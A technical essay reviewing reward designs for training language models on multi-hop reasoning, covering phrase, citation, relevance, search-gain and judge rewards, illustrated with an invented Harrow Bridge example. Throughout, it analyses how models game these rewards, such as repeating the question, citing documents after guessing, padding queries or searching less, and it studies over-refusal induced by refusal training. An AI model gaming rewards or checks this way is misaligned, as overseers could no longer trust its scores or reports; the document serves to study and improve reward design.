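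The advantage over guessing is fragile, however. The question mentions the Harrow Bridge, so if the model writes "the designer of the Harrow Bridge" in response 4, the guess also gets 1.5. So would "Tolvik designed Ilse Maren, who was born in the Harrow Bridge", because the formula checks that the entities appear, not whether the trace relates them correctly. Kansal and Jha's pseudocode describes comparing triples, which would include the relations, but their formula counts only entities.

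One of the paper's sample responses answers a question about treatment for a 17-year-old cancer patient, where the correct option concerns birth defects caused by anabolic steroids. The trace states that the patient is "not yet of childbearing age", but later uses the possibility of pregnancy to justify the correct option. Checking the answer or checking for medical terms would not catch the false statement.

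The path reward may also contribute fairly little. Accuracy rose by 11.3 points from the supervised baseline to the best combination, but the negative binary reward alone accounted for 8.7 of those points, and the path reward added 2.7.

With the 14-billion-parameter model, the best combination scored 83.62%, compared with 75.95% for supervised fine-tuning on all the training questions. The improvement was largest on five-hop questions, at 11.1 points, even though the training questions had at most three hops. Accuracy was no higher on test questions that shared longer chains with the training set, so memorized chains probably don't explain the improvement. But Kansal and Jha report no 14-billion-parameter run with only an answer reward, so the model might have improved on longer questions without any reward for the path.

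### Rewarding phrases without checking answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by training a model with only a phrase reward. They first trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with an ordinary answer reward, then picked 40 phrases that were common in its outputs and suggested useful reasoning. They then trained the original model on the same problems, rewarding these phrases without checking the answers. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected score with a second network instead of a group average.

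The reward for connective phrases gives full credit even to wrong answers, yet accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%. The ordinary answer reward reached 75.85%. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, also peaked close to the accuracy it achieved with the answer reward.

Only about nine of the 40 phrases express a cause or consequence, including "therefore", "thus", "because we" and "as a result". Others introduce a plan, such as "I need to" and "let's first". About a dozen concern checking, trying again or failing, such as "wait", "try again" and "not correct". One entry is misspelled as "makes sence", so a model would get no credit for the correct spelling. The experiment therefore tests a whole style of working through problems and provides little evidence about connectives specifically.

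Lv and colleagues describe giving 0.025 each time a phrase appears, up to a total of 1. Their example code instead checks whether each phrase appears at all:

reward = max(0, distinct phrases / 40 − repetition penalty)

By this formula, writing "therefore" ten times is worth no more than writing it once, and a perfect score requires all 40 phrases.

The repetition penalty in the code is weaker than it looks. It divides the number of different 20-word sequences that occur more than once by the total number of sequences in the text, so a repeated sequence adds only one to the numerator however often it appears. A varied 200-word passage written twice would lose 0.48, but the same passage written ten times would lose only 0.10. A designer who reuses the code should count every repeat.

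After the peak, accuracy declined. Lv and colleagues found that the model kept going back over its earlier reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. In one example, it had already found the correct option but carried on. It approached the problem from a different viewpoint each time, which avoided the repetition penalty.

They call this overthinking. The phrase list probably encouraged it, because a model that solves a problem at the first attempt has no reason to write "try again" or "doesn't work". To score highly, it has to keep finding fault with its own work. A list containing only "therefore" and its synonyms might not have this effect, but it could lead the model to write a string of trivial conclusions instead.

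According to Lv and colleagues, Qwen had already learned to reason from its original training text, and the phrase reward produced the early improvement by making it use that ability more often. The reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so it can't have taught the model new mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even with a perfectly accurate answer reward, which they attribute to weaker reasoning ability at the start.

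This is plausible, but the starting score of 5% is low enough that some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its solutions properly, since the program only accepts answers in the required format. The peak score also overstates how well the phrase reward works by itself. Lv and colleagues picked the peak from a curve of test scores, and someone training with phrases alone would need correct answers to know when to stop.

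The phrase reward worked better as a small supplement. The model answered open-ended requests, and a reward model (a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer) scored the final answer. Answers that scored below 0.5 also received a tenth of the phrase reward for their trace. Without the phrase reward, a model trained with a 65%-accurate reward model trailed one trained with an 85%-accurate reward model by 25 percentage points in net wins. Adding the phrase reward reduced the gap to 8 points, and training did not collapse.

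These comparisons are the best evidence in favour of phrase rewards, because GPT-4o and the human judges saw only the final answers, so the phrases in the trace can't have influenced them directly. Lv and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 because it made responses much longer, while a weight of 1 changed response length little compared with the original reward model. They don't explain why the smaller bonus had the larger effect.

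### The dispute over noisy rewards

Lv and colleagues also tested what happens when the answer reward is often wrong. They reversed the reward for every response to randomly chosen questions, so that correct answers got 0 and wrong answers got 1. With 40% of questions reversed, the peak score on MATH-500 was still 72.02%. At 50%, training collapsed. They took the 40% result as a sign that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding, which led them to try the phrase reward.

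Simple averaging might explain it just as well. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability of reversal. The average reward is:

(1 − p)c + p(1 − c) = p + (1 − 2p)c

When p is 0.4, correct answers get an average reward of 0.6 and wrong answers get 0.4, so the reward still favours correct answers, but less strongly. When p is 0.5, both get the same average reward, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The pattern of tolerance followed by sudden collapse can therefore occur even if wrong answers have no value.

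Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the broader claim that models can learn almost as well from incorrect answer keys as from correct ones. They mainly challenge an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025), which trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognized a correct answer written in a different form.

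After a check with GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection of samples, 16.4% of the data was removed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. Even with only 10% wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Real mistakes in a dataset for writing database queries caused similar harm, and correcting the training data raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

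Zhu and Kang object that the random reversal used by Lv and colleagues is not a realistic kind of error. Actual answer keys and checking programs tend to make the same mistake every time, so a model can learn the mistake. This is a good reason not to rely on the 40% figure, although Zhu and Kang did not repeat the reversal experiment. Their objection does not affect the peak of 70.21%, because they did not test or mention the phrase reward.

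A similar experiment used a format reward, which gave the model 1 for putting its answer in a box and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer was correct. Models trained with this reward did at least as well as models trained on wrong answers. The models trained on wrong answers did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had several.

A reward that ignores correctness can therefore raise single-attempt scores on mathematics without increasing the number of problems the model can solve. The phrase reward may have had the same effect. Lv and colleagues report only single-attempt accuracy, and a format reward in the same set-up would have been a useful comparison.

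### Searching for better reward functions

Designers can also use a search to choose the reward. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) asked the language model Kimi K2 to write short programs that score responses to school mathematics problems. These programs could measure anything in the text, such as its length, structure or wording.

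The search ran for five rounds of ten rewards each. For each candidate reward, Ahmadi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps and measured its F1 on the test questions. They then gave the rankings to Kimi K2 and asked it for new ideas. Every candidate was added to the same three basic rewards, two for format and one for the answer. The answer reward gave 3 points for an exact match and −1.5 for a clearly wrong number.

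With only the basic rewards, the model scored an F1 of 0.609. The candidates from the first round averaged 0.596, so adding a plausible-looking reward slightly reduced the score on average. By the fifth round the average was 0.632, and the best single reward reached 0.787. The best combination of rewards reached 0.795, with an accuracy of 66.0%.

These top scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Ahmadi and colleagues used the same 1,319 test questions to rank the rewards, guide the search and report the results. Retraining the best combination three times gave an average F1 of 0.785, which makes a lucky training run an unlikely explanation, but retraining doesn't correct for reusing the test questions.

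The failures are at least as useful to someone designing a phrase reward. A combination of five randomly chosen rewards scored only 0.047, even with the basic rewards still on. Ahmadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking process matters more than the number of rewards. But one bad reward among the five could also have ruined the run, and a single random draw can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a designer should train with each new reward separately before combining it with others, which Kansal and Jha did not do in their experiment.

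### Connectives as decision points

There is a more theoretical argument for rewarding connectives, which comes from how uncertain a model is when it writes them. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that position is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero when the model is certain, and it is higher when several tokens are about equally likely.

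Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "thus", "because", "since", "however" and "wait", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found high entropy in words such as "first", "recall" and "thus", and describes them as points where the model decides how its reasoning will proceed. In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, logical connectives had high entropy more often than any other category of token, whatever threshold was used.

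Besides counting words, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, separately for high-entropy positions and the rest. Lowering it at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. They also tried reinforcement learning that updated the model only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. This matched ordinary training for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.7 points higher than ordinary training on the 2024 problems and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 problems. Updating only the other 80% worked much less well.

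This is good evidence that a small share of positions matters a lot for mathematics, but it doesn't show that rewarding "thus" would help. Wang and colleagues reinforced choices based on whether the answer was correct. If "thus" led to a wrong answer, training made it less likely at that point, whereas a phrase reward makes it more likely regardless of what comes next.

Uncertainty about a connective can be unimportant, as in the Harrow Bridge example. Suppose the model has correctly cited D1 and D4 and is equally likely to continue with "Therefore" or "The". The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is just above Wang and colleagues' threshold. But both words lead to "the designer was born in Tolvik", as in responses 1 and 2.

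The choice that determined the answer came earlier, when the model had written "According to D1, Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge. According to D" and had to pick the next document. If it had a 90% chance of choosing D4 and a 10% chance of choosing D5, the entropy was only 0.33, which is below the threshold.

A phrase reward could also remove the uncertainty that made connectives interesting. If training raises the probability of "Therefore" from 50% to 99%, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06, and the model writes the word almost automatically. Wang and colleagues' temperature results suggest that reducing uncertainty at such positions can be harmful, although they changed the temperature at all high-entropy positions together, not just at connectives.

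Other work gives more reasons for caution about entropy itself:

- It belongs to a position in the text, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the same word can be uncertain in one sentence and automatic in another. *ARES* (2025), which trains models that also process images, found that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where the reasoning changes direction. Averaging over a short window of tokens identified the important points better.
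- *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy is only a proxy for uncertainty, and that concentrating on high-entropy tokens can make a model's exploration too scattered.
- *HTPO* (2026) found connectives among the high-entropy tokens of both correct and incorrect responses. The high-entropy tokens in incorrect responses had higher entropy overall, so uncertainty at a connective may be a sign that the model is lost.

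Writing "therefore" may still help a model that tends to list facts from each document and stop there, because the word commits it to stating a conclusion. But the word would have the same effect after the model cites D5, and the conclusion would then be Grenna.

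## Rewarding sources and intermediate facts instead of phrases

A developer who knows which documents a question needs can reward the model for citing them instead of for using certain phrases. Other rewards score how relevant the reasoning is to the question, or how much each search helped. All of these rewards are harder to satisfy with empty words than a phrase reward is, but none checks that the conclusion follows.

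### Citing the needed documents

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions and cite its sources. They call the result RAG-RL. They took about 5,000 training questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then a list of supporting passages, and the reward for the list is:

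citation reward = 5 × recall − 2 × w

Recall is the share of the needed documents that the model lists, and w is the number of unneeded documents it lists. A correct answer earns another 5 points. Good formatting earns fewer points, but a badly formatted response gets nothing for its answer or citations.

Here are the scores of the four Harrow Bridge responses, assuming each lists the documents it cited in its reasoning. The format reward is the same for all four, so it cancels out.

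| Response | Citation reward | Citation and answer | Advantage with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: valid join, no connective | 5 | 10 | +0.77 |
| 2: valid join with "Therefore" | 5 | 10 | +0.77 |
| 3: wrong person's birthplace | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.67 |
| 4: guess from D4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | +0.13 |

The two valid joins score the same, as they should. The citation reward alone would give the guess an advantage of −0.40, but the answer reward raises its total slightly above the group's average, so training still reinforces it slightly.

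The penalty is meant to stop the model from listing every document. Listing all six Harrow Bridge documents would earn 5 − 8 = −3. With only one distractor, though, listing all three passages earns 3, which beats the 2.5 for listing one correct passage. When a question needs two documents, adding a doubtful one gains 2.5 points if it is needed and loses 2 if it isn't, so including a document raises the expected score if it has more than a 44% chance of being needed. When a question needs four documents, the gain is only 1.25 and the threshold rises to 62%. The same weights therefore discourage citing on longer chains, where the model has more to find. Dividing the penalty by the number of needed documents would keep the threshold constant.

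Huang and colleagues got their best results on MuSiQue when half the training questions had at most one distractor and the other half had the full set. Answer F1 rose from 25.9 to 47.2, and citation F1 from 25.4 to 64.5. But a model rewarded only for its format reached an answer F1 of 41.3 and a citation F1 of 42.2. The format reward also penalized excess text, so part of this improvement may come from shorter answers.

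The answer and citation rewards together contributed the remaining 5.9 points for answers and 22.3 for citations. Huang and colleagues removed both rewards at once, so their comparison can't show whether learning to cite made the model better at answering.

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary either. When every training question had the full set of distractors, ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses scored 42.8 for answers and 63.3 for citations, compared with 40.9 and 53.1 for GRPO. Fine-tuning did much worse with the mixture of easy and hard questions, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good responses to the hard ones.

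### Paying extra when everything is right

In *Towards Transparent RAG*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) reward citations in a system called TRACE. The model first lists the documents it considers useful, then writes its analysis, then answers. The list earns 1 point if it matches the needed documents exactly, 0.5 if it contains at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. The right format and a correct answer earn 1 point each. A response with full marks on all three earns a bonus of 10.

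This bonus discourages guessing. Without it, the Harrow Bridge responses score 3, 3, 1.5 and 2.5. The last is the guess, and its score equals the group average, so its advantage is zero. With the bonus, the scores are 13, 13, 1.5 and 2.5, and the guess's advantage falls to −0.91. Training then discourages a correct answer with an incomplete list almost as strongly as a wrong answer, whose advantage is −1.09. Other citation rewards could use the same bonus, though there may be few perfect responses to reward early in training.

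Ren and colleagues trained on 25,000 questions from the same three datasets and tested on 500 from each. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average exact-match accuracy rose from 35.7% to 56.3%. Ordinary GRPO with only format and answer rewards reached 49.5%. The citation reward may not account for all of the 6.8-point difference, because TRACE also changes the order of the response and how the training program estimates drift from the reference model.

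The citation scores are hard to interpret because listing a single needed document earns half marks. On MuSiQue, TRACE scored 59.5%, up from 48.4% before training. A model could score 59.5% by always listing at least one needed document but listing the exact set only 19% of the time. TRACE answered 40.0% of these questions correctly, so more than half of its correct answers could have come with a list that missed needed documents or included unneeded ones.

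Ren and colleagues also trained the model without the bonus and tracked its scores on HotpotQA. Between steps 25 and 95, the citation score fell from 86.2% to 13.6%, while accuracy rose from 58.4% to 60.4%. They describe the model as taking shortcuts, but unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation. The ordinary citation reward was still on, so the model lost points when it stopped citing the right documents, and its format score also fell, from 99.4% to 86.0%.

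Answer accuracy barely fell in either case. The full system reached 62.8%, and a 2.4-point difference on 500 questions could easily be chance. A model can apparently answer just as well while listing the wrong documents, so correct citations may not be what makes its answers correct.

### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues object in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a model can choose its answer first and add the citation afterwards. The citation may then be correct, meaning that the document supports the answer, even though the document did not influence the answer.

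This is also the easiest way to game a citation reward. The model guesses Tolvik from D4, picks out the name Ilse Maren there, and looks for another document that contains it. It finds D1, and its citation list gets the full reward. Here the model has nearly made the join backwards, because D1 does identify her as the bridge's designer. The difference shows when the guess is wrong, since a model that guessed Grenna would find D2, which is about a tunnel, and would have to abandon its answer instead of citing D2 anyway.

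RAG-RL's format puts the citations last, so the citations in a response cannot influence its answer. The citation reward can still improve the reasoning indirectly, because every token in the response shares the same advantage. But the results suggest that citation quality and answer quality are only loosely connected. In a larger training run on MuSiQue, Huang and colleagues found that citation F1 fell from 76.3 on two-hop questions to 50.9 on four-hop questions, while answer F1 fell only from 57.0 to 51.2.

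Ren and colleagues respond by putting the list first, so that the analysis and answer can depend on it and the model can't write it to fit an answer it has already given. In their example, a model trained with ordinary GRPO confused a governor's political party with that of an official who served under him. The TRACE model first listed the two needed documents and then gave the official's party.

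The new order is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the list. The model reads all the documents before writing, so it could choose Tolvik while reading and then list D1 and D4 because they fit that answer. A better test would be to change the list and see whether the answer changes accordingly. A later section covers such interventions.

Ren and colleagues also argue that the datasets force the model to use the labelled documents, because the information in the paragraphs doesn't overlap. That is hard to reconcile with Min and colleagues' finding that most of the HotpotQA bridge questions they examined didn't require combining information from two paragraphs. Citation rewards can do harm on such questions. If the model can identify the answer from one paragraph, an accurate list of what it used would contain only that paragraph, but the model must cite the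 second one too to get the full reward. This trains it to cite a document it didn't need. Filtering out these questions first is therefore more important with a citation reward than without one.

### Reasoning that is more relevant than any document

A different approach avoids labels for the needed documents. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, reward reasoning that is more relevant to the question than any single document. For a question q, reasoning r and a set of documents D, the reward is:

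relevance reward = Rel(q, r) − max over d in D of Rel(q, d)

Rel is the score from RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that search systems use to rank documents. The idea is that D1 covers the bridge and D4 covers the birthplace, so reasoning that combines them should match the question better than either document alone.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B with Proximal Policy Optimization on BeerQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. Some training prompts contained only the needed documents, some added distractors, and some replaced all the needed documents with distractors. In the last case, the correct response was a fixed refusal code.

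The full method, called RSRR, combines the relevance reward with several others. A correct answer or correct refusal earns a bonus that grows from 3 to 7 points during training, and a wrong one loses the same amount. A response also gains or loses 1 point depending on whether its format is right, and loses 2 points if it doesn't end properly. A separate reward model scores general quality, with a weight of 0.8. The comparison run used the same training without the relevance reward.

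| | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA accuracy, needed documents only | 59.6% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| BeerQA accuracy, with distractors | 54.2% | 49.8% | 67.8% |
| BeerQA correct refusals, needed documents replaced | 68.3% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Wrong refusals, needed documents only, four datasets | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrong refusals, with distractors, four datasets | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

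These are large accuracy gains for one extra term. Part of the gain comes from the model refusing less often. On BeerQA with distractors, wrong refusals fell from 28.7% without the relevance reward to 16.2% with it, which could account for up to 12.5 points of the 18-point gain. But assuming the two sets of figures come from the same responses, accuracy on the questions the model tried to answer also rose, from about 70% to 81%.

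On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the model without the relevance reward wrongly refused 92.1% of questions with distractors but answered 29.5% correctly. These figures add up to more than 100%. Accuracy is an average over three prompts, but the refusal rates may come from only one of them, which could explain the discrepancy.

StrategyQA also strongly affects the average. Across the other three datasets, the average wrong-refusal rate with distractors is 16.9% before training, 31.9% after training without the relevance reward, and 19.8% after training with it. The relevance reward therefore removed most of the wrong refusals that training otherwise added on those datasets. On StrategyQA it hardly helped, and accuracy with distractors fell from 36.8% before training to 34.5%. Rajapakse and de Rijke suggest that the documents often leave StrategyQA's reasoning steps implicit, which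 makes a cautious model refuse.

The answer reward makes some over-refusal likely. A correct refusal earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the model maximizes its expected reward by refusing whenever it estimates that the evidence is more likely to be missing than its answer is to be correct. On a hard question, that can mean refusing even when the evidence is probably there. The relevance reward encourages answering instead if a ranking model scores text that gives an answer higher than text that explains why there isn't one.

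### Why relevance does not establish an inference

Subtracting the highest document score from Rel(q, r) adds almost nothing to the training. Every response to a given prompt has the same documents, so this score is the same for all of them. In GRPO, it would cancel out when the group mean is subtracted, leaving the same advantages as Rel(q, r) alone. With Proximal Policy Optimization, the network that estimates the expected score can learn to predict the document score from the prompt. Responses also get no extra reward for crossing the threshold, so the training rewards relevant reasoning in general, whether or not it scores higher than the best document.

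The ranking model also receives only the question and the reasoning, so it could not check "Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge and was born in Grenna" against D4.

As an invented example, suppose the ranking model gives D1 a score of 6, the highest of any document. It gives responses 1, 2 and 3 a score of 8, since each mentions the bridge, its designer and a birthplace, and gives response 4 a score of 5, since it never mentions the bridge. The rewards are then +2, +2, +2 and −1. GRPO would give response 3, which has the wrong birthplace, the same advantage of +0.58 as the valid joins in responses 1 and 2, while the guess in response 4 would get −1.73. A careful ranking model might score response 3 lower for switching from Maren to Aslund, but it is designed to find text on the right subject, and such text can still be wrong.

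If response 4, the guess, began with "The question asks where the designer of the Harrow Bridge was born", it would contain most of the question's words and could score as well as the others. Repeating the question is the easiest way to game this reward. The separate answer reward still penalizes the wrong answer, Grenna, but it wouldn't penalize a guess that happened to be correct.

The reason the relevance reward worked so well is less clear. It may have taught the model to write out the facts the question asks about before answering, which could lead to more joins. Rajapakse and de Rijke measured accuracy and refusals, but not whether the traces contained valid links. Their refusal test also removes every needed document, so a model could pass by noticing that nothing in the prompt mentions the bridge. Removing D4 but keeping D1 would be a much more informative test.

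### Finding all the evidence

When the model searches for its own documents, a developer can reward it for what it finds. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, reward evidence coverage, which is the share of the needed documents that appear anywhere in the search results:

coverage = |retrieved ∩ needed| / |needed|

The total reward is half coverage and half answer correctness. Coverage here counts documents in the search results, not names in the trace as path coverage did in the medical experiment, so the model can't raise it by mentioning the right entities.

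Coverage can't distinguish between responses to the Harrow Bridge prompt, because the prompt already contains all six documents and every response scores 1. If the model had to search instead, and each response found only the documents it cites, responses 1 and 2 would score 1 and responses 3 and 4 would score 0.5. A model that found D1 and D4 but answered "Grenna" would also score 1.

The easiest way to game coverage is to run many broad searches, because irrelevant results aren't penalized. The limit on searches and text restricts this tactic, which doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. On HotpotQA, the trained model ran about three searches per question, and only 9.8% of those searches came after it had found everything it needed.

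Han and colleagues studied training on cheap hardware, where the model can write only a few responses to each question. Most of these responses find none of the needed documents, and small models trained only on answers tend to stop searching and rely on memory. Their system, DAVID-GRPO, therefore starts with four example searches by an expert model. Without these examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored zero on every benchmark.

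They also added a procedure for groups in which no response gets full marks. The software takes the best response, cuts it off after the last search that found a new needed document, and has the model continue from there. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the worst response in the group. The table shows average exact-match accuracy on six multi-hop benchmarks. All runs used the same expert examples.

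| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| Answer and coverage | 20.0% | 33.5% |
| Answer and coverage, with continuation | 22.0% | 37.7% |

Coverage helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's accuracy when used without continuation. Perhaps the larger model already had enough correct answers to learn from, so giving half the reward to coverage mostly weakened a useful signal. The drop could also be noise, since repeated runs of the smaller model had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

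The reward requires a list of the documents needed for each training question, but people don't have to write it. Han and colleagues made chains of Wikipedia articles by following the links between them, and had a 3-billion-parameter model write a question for each chain. The smaller model scored 22.6% after training on 4,000 of these questions, about the same as after training on HotpotQA's own annotations (22.0%).

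### Raising the probability of the right answer

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, need only the right answer, with no list of documents. They reward a search according to how much its results raise the probability that the model gives to that answer. The comparison is with results from searches for other questions, which have a similar length but should be irrelevant. With ℓ again standing for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the gain from search t is:

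gain = ℓ(A | actual results) − average of ℓ(A | irrelevant results)

Both contexts include everything the model wrote and found before search t. Liang and colleagues average over three sets of irrelevant results. They treat gains between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero, reduce other negative gains to a tenth of their value, and compress values beyond 3. They multiply the result by 0.3, divide it by the length of the search query, and add it to the advantages of the query's tokens. The reasoning and the answer get the ordinary advantage.

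The invented log-probabilities from the section on choosing questions show how this treats the Harrow Bridge. Suppose each search returns one document, and that irrelevant documents have the same effect as none. The gains before processing are:

| Order of searches | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| D1, then D4 | −6.00 − (−7.00) = 1.00 | −0.05 − (−6.00) = 5.95 |
| D4, then D1 | −0.45 − (−7.00) = 6.55 | −0.05 − (−0.45) = 0.40 |

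The first row shows the searches that responses 1 and 2 would make, which earn 1.00 and, after compression, 4.37. Response 4 stops after finding D4 and earns 4.52 for one search. Finding D1 next would turn its guess into a join, but the gain of 0.40 would count as zero. Response 3 earns 1.00 for finding D1, but finding D5 lowers the probability of Tolvik and brings at most a small penalty.

Rival chains help here too, because finding D1 after D4 increases the reward more when the earlier results contain other plausible towns. Without them, the model gets little reward for finding the fact that makes the conclusion valid.

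The experiments trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of single-hop and multi-hop questions. The gain reward raised average exact-match accuracy on seven benchmarks from 40.3% to 43.0%, and added about 6.4% to training time. The details of the method turned out to matter a good deal:

- Without dividing by query length, accuracy was 40.8%. The model had learned to write unnecessarily long queries, because every extra token collected the bonus.
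- With full penalties for negative gains, it was 39.1%, worse than with no gain reward. The model avoided penalties by searching less.
- When the reasoning tokens before each query also received the bonus, it was 42.2%, and when every token did, 41.3%.

The last result is a reason to be cautious about using the same signal to improve reasoning. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gain measures the quality of the query, so using it to reward other text only adds noise.

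A developer with a fixed set of documents could try measuring the probability of the right answer after each sentence of the trace instead. Liang and colleagues describe a related method, IGPO, which measures the change from one turn to the next. For the Harrow Bridge, the model might start with a 50% chance of answering "Tolvik", a log-probability of −0.69. By the end of responses 1, 2 and 4, the probability of Tolvik is close to 100%, so the changes in log-probability add up to about +0.69 in each case. By the end of response 3, the probability of Grenna is close to 100% instead, so the total for Tolvik is strongly negative.

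The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the total depends only on the first and last values. Like an outcome reward, it gives a correct guess as much credit as an answer reached by joining facts. Scoring each sentence could still help training identify a bad step, but the easiest way for the model to earn the reward early is to write "The answer is Tolvik" in the first sentence.

### Did the models get better at joining?

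A model that gets better at searching or citing will often answer better without having improved at combining facts. Supplying only the needed documents helps separate these effects because the model no longer has to find them. Huang and colleagues did this for MuSiQue. Answer F1 was 41.2 before training, 58.0 with the format reward alone, and 65.1 with all the rewards. The answer and citation rewards therefore added 7.1 points, slightly more than the 5.9 they added when there were distractors. Rajapakse and de Rijke's result also suggests that the gains don't come only from finding the right documents. With only the needed documents, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 75.3%, and fewer wrong refusals can explain only 2.6 of those 11.9 points.

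This suggests that the rewards improved more than document selection. But removing the distractors also removes the competing answers, so a model that has become better at spotting birthplaces will seem better at combining facts across documents. A fairer test would supply the needed documents along with a competing chain of facts that leads to a different answer.

The evidence from IG-Search is mostly about finding documents rather than combining facts from them. The gain reward raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on the multi-hop benchmarks, but also by 1.9 points on the single-hop ones, which don't require combining facts. With the reward, a larger share of searches returned a document containing the right answer.

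On multi-hop questions, the average gain was 0.91 for the first search, 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third. Liang and colleagues see this decline as natural diminishing returns. But in a chain like the Harrow Bridge, the second search should gain far more than the first, because the first finds only the bridge entity. The larger gain from the first search suggests that it often found the final answer.

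The paper's own examples fit this reading. In one, the model had to name the director of the film that won Best Picture for 1994. Its first search returned a passage that identified *Forrest Gump* as the winner and Robert Zemeckis as the director, which was enough to answer the question. The search earned a high gain of 1.58. The model then searched again and answered with the name of the film's producer. The query was good, so rewarding it was reasonable, but the model failed to use what it had found.

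Han and colleagues' results show the same gap more systematically. On HotpotQA, adding the coverage reward raised the share of questions for which the smaller model found every needed document from 18.5% to 27.4%, but accuracy rose only from 20.8% to 23.3%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the model can answer some questions without the documents; a competing system that had stopped searching altogether still got 12.9% right.

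They also intervened on MuSiQue questions with three or four hops, where the trained model scored 3.2% and 2.5% respectively. Adding the document containing the answer to the end of the search results left the first score unchanged and lowered the second to 1.7%. Replacing one of the last retrieved documents with it raised the scores to 8.2% and 5.7%. Han and colleagues take this to mean that too much text, or distracting text, is a problem in addition to missing evidence. The model was still wrong more than 90% of the time when it had the document containing the answer. Some earlier documents in the chain were probably missing too, so the test doesn't isolate the model's ability to join facts, but it does show that finding the last document can help a small model very little.

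## Using a language model to judge whether the inference holds

During training, a developer can use a second language model, called a judge, to check whether the conclusion in every response follows from the premises. None of the rewards described so far checks this.

### Scoring a link

The judge first splits the trace into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. "The designer was born in Tolvik" becomes "The designer of the Harrow Bridge was born in Tolvik". It then finds the document behind each premise, and finally decides whether the premises support the conclusion. A short rubric could have four questions:

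1. Does the cited document state each premise?
2. Do the premises come from at least two documents?
3. Do the premises establish the conclusion, with nothing added?
4. Does the conclusion need every premise?

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Link | If the judge sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: valid join, no connective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| 2: valid join with "Therefore" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
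| 3: wrong person's birthplace | Yes | Yes | No | – | Fail | Fail |
| 4: guess from D4 | Yes | No | No | – | Fail | Pass |

A judge given only the final answer and the answer key would pass response 4, the guess. If the judge is given everything at once, it might still pass the response by supplying the missing premise from D1. For the third question, it is therefore safer to give the judge only the premises and the conclusion.

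### Adding a judge to multi-hop training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models with a judge on the setting that matters here, multi-hop questions with supplied documents. In their system, CRAFT, the model writes a plan, a list of documents, its reasoning and an answer. Fixed rules award up to 1 point each for the format, the answer and the document list, as in Ren and colleagues' TRACE. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, adds up to 1 more by answering four yes/no questions:

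- Does the reasoning follow the plan?
- Does it cite only the listed documents?
- Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
- Do the cited documents support the claims?

The judge reward is the share of yeses, so an invalid inference may lower the score by only 0.25 points. Without the judge, the Harrow Bridge guess would have an advantage of zero, as in TRACE without its bonus. Suppose the judge answers no to the third question for response 3, no to the first and third for the guess, and yes otherwise. The four responses then score 4, 4, 2.25 and 3, and the guess, which scores 3, has an advantage of −0.42. If the judge instead answers yes to every question for the guess, the guess's advantage is +0.09, and training slightly reinforces it.

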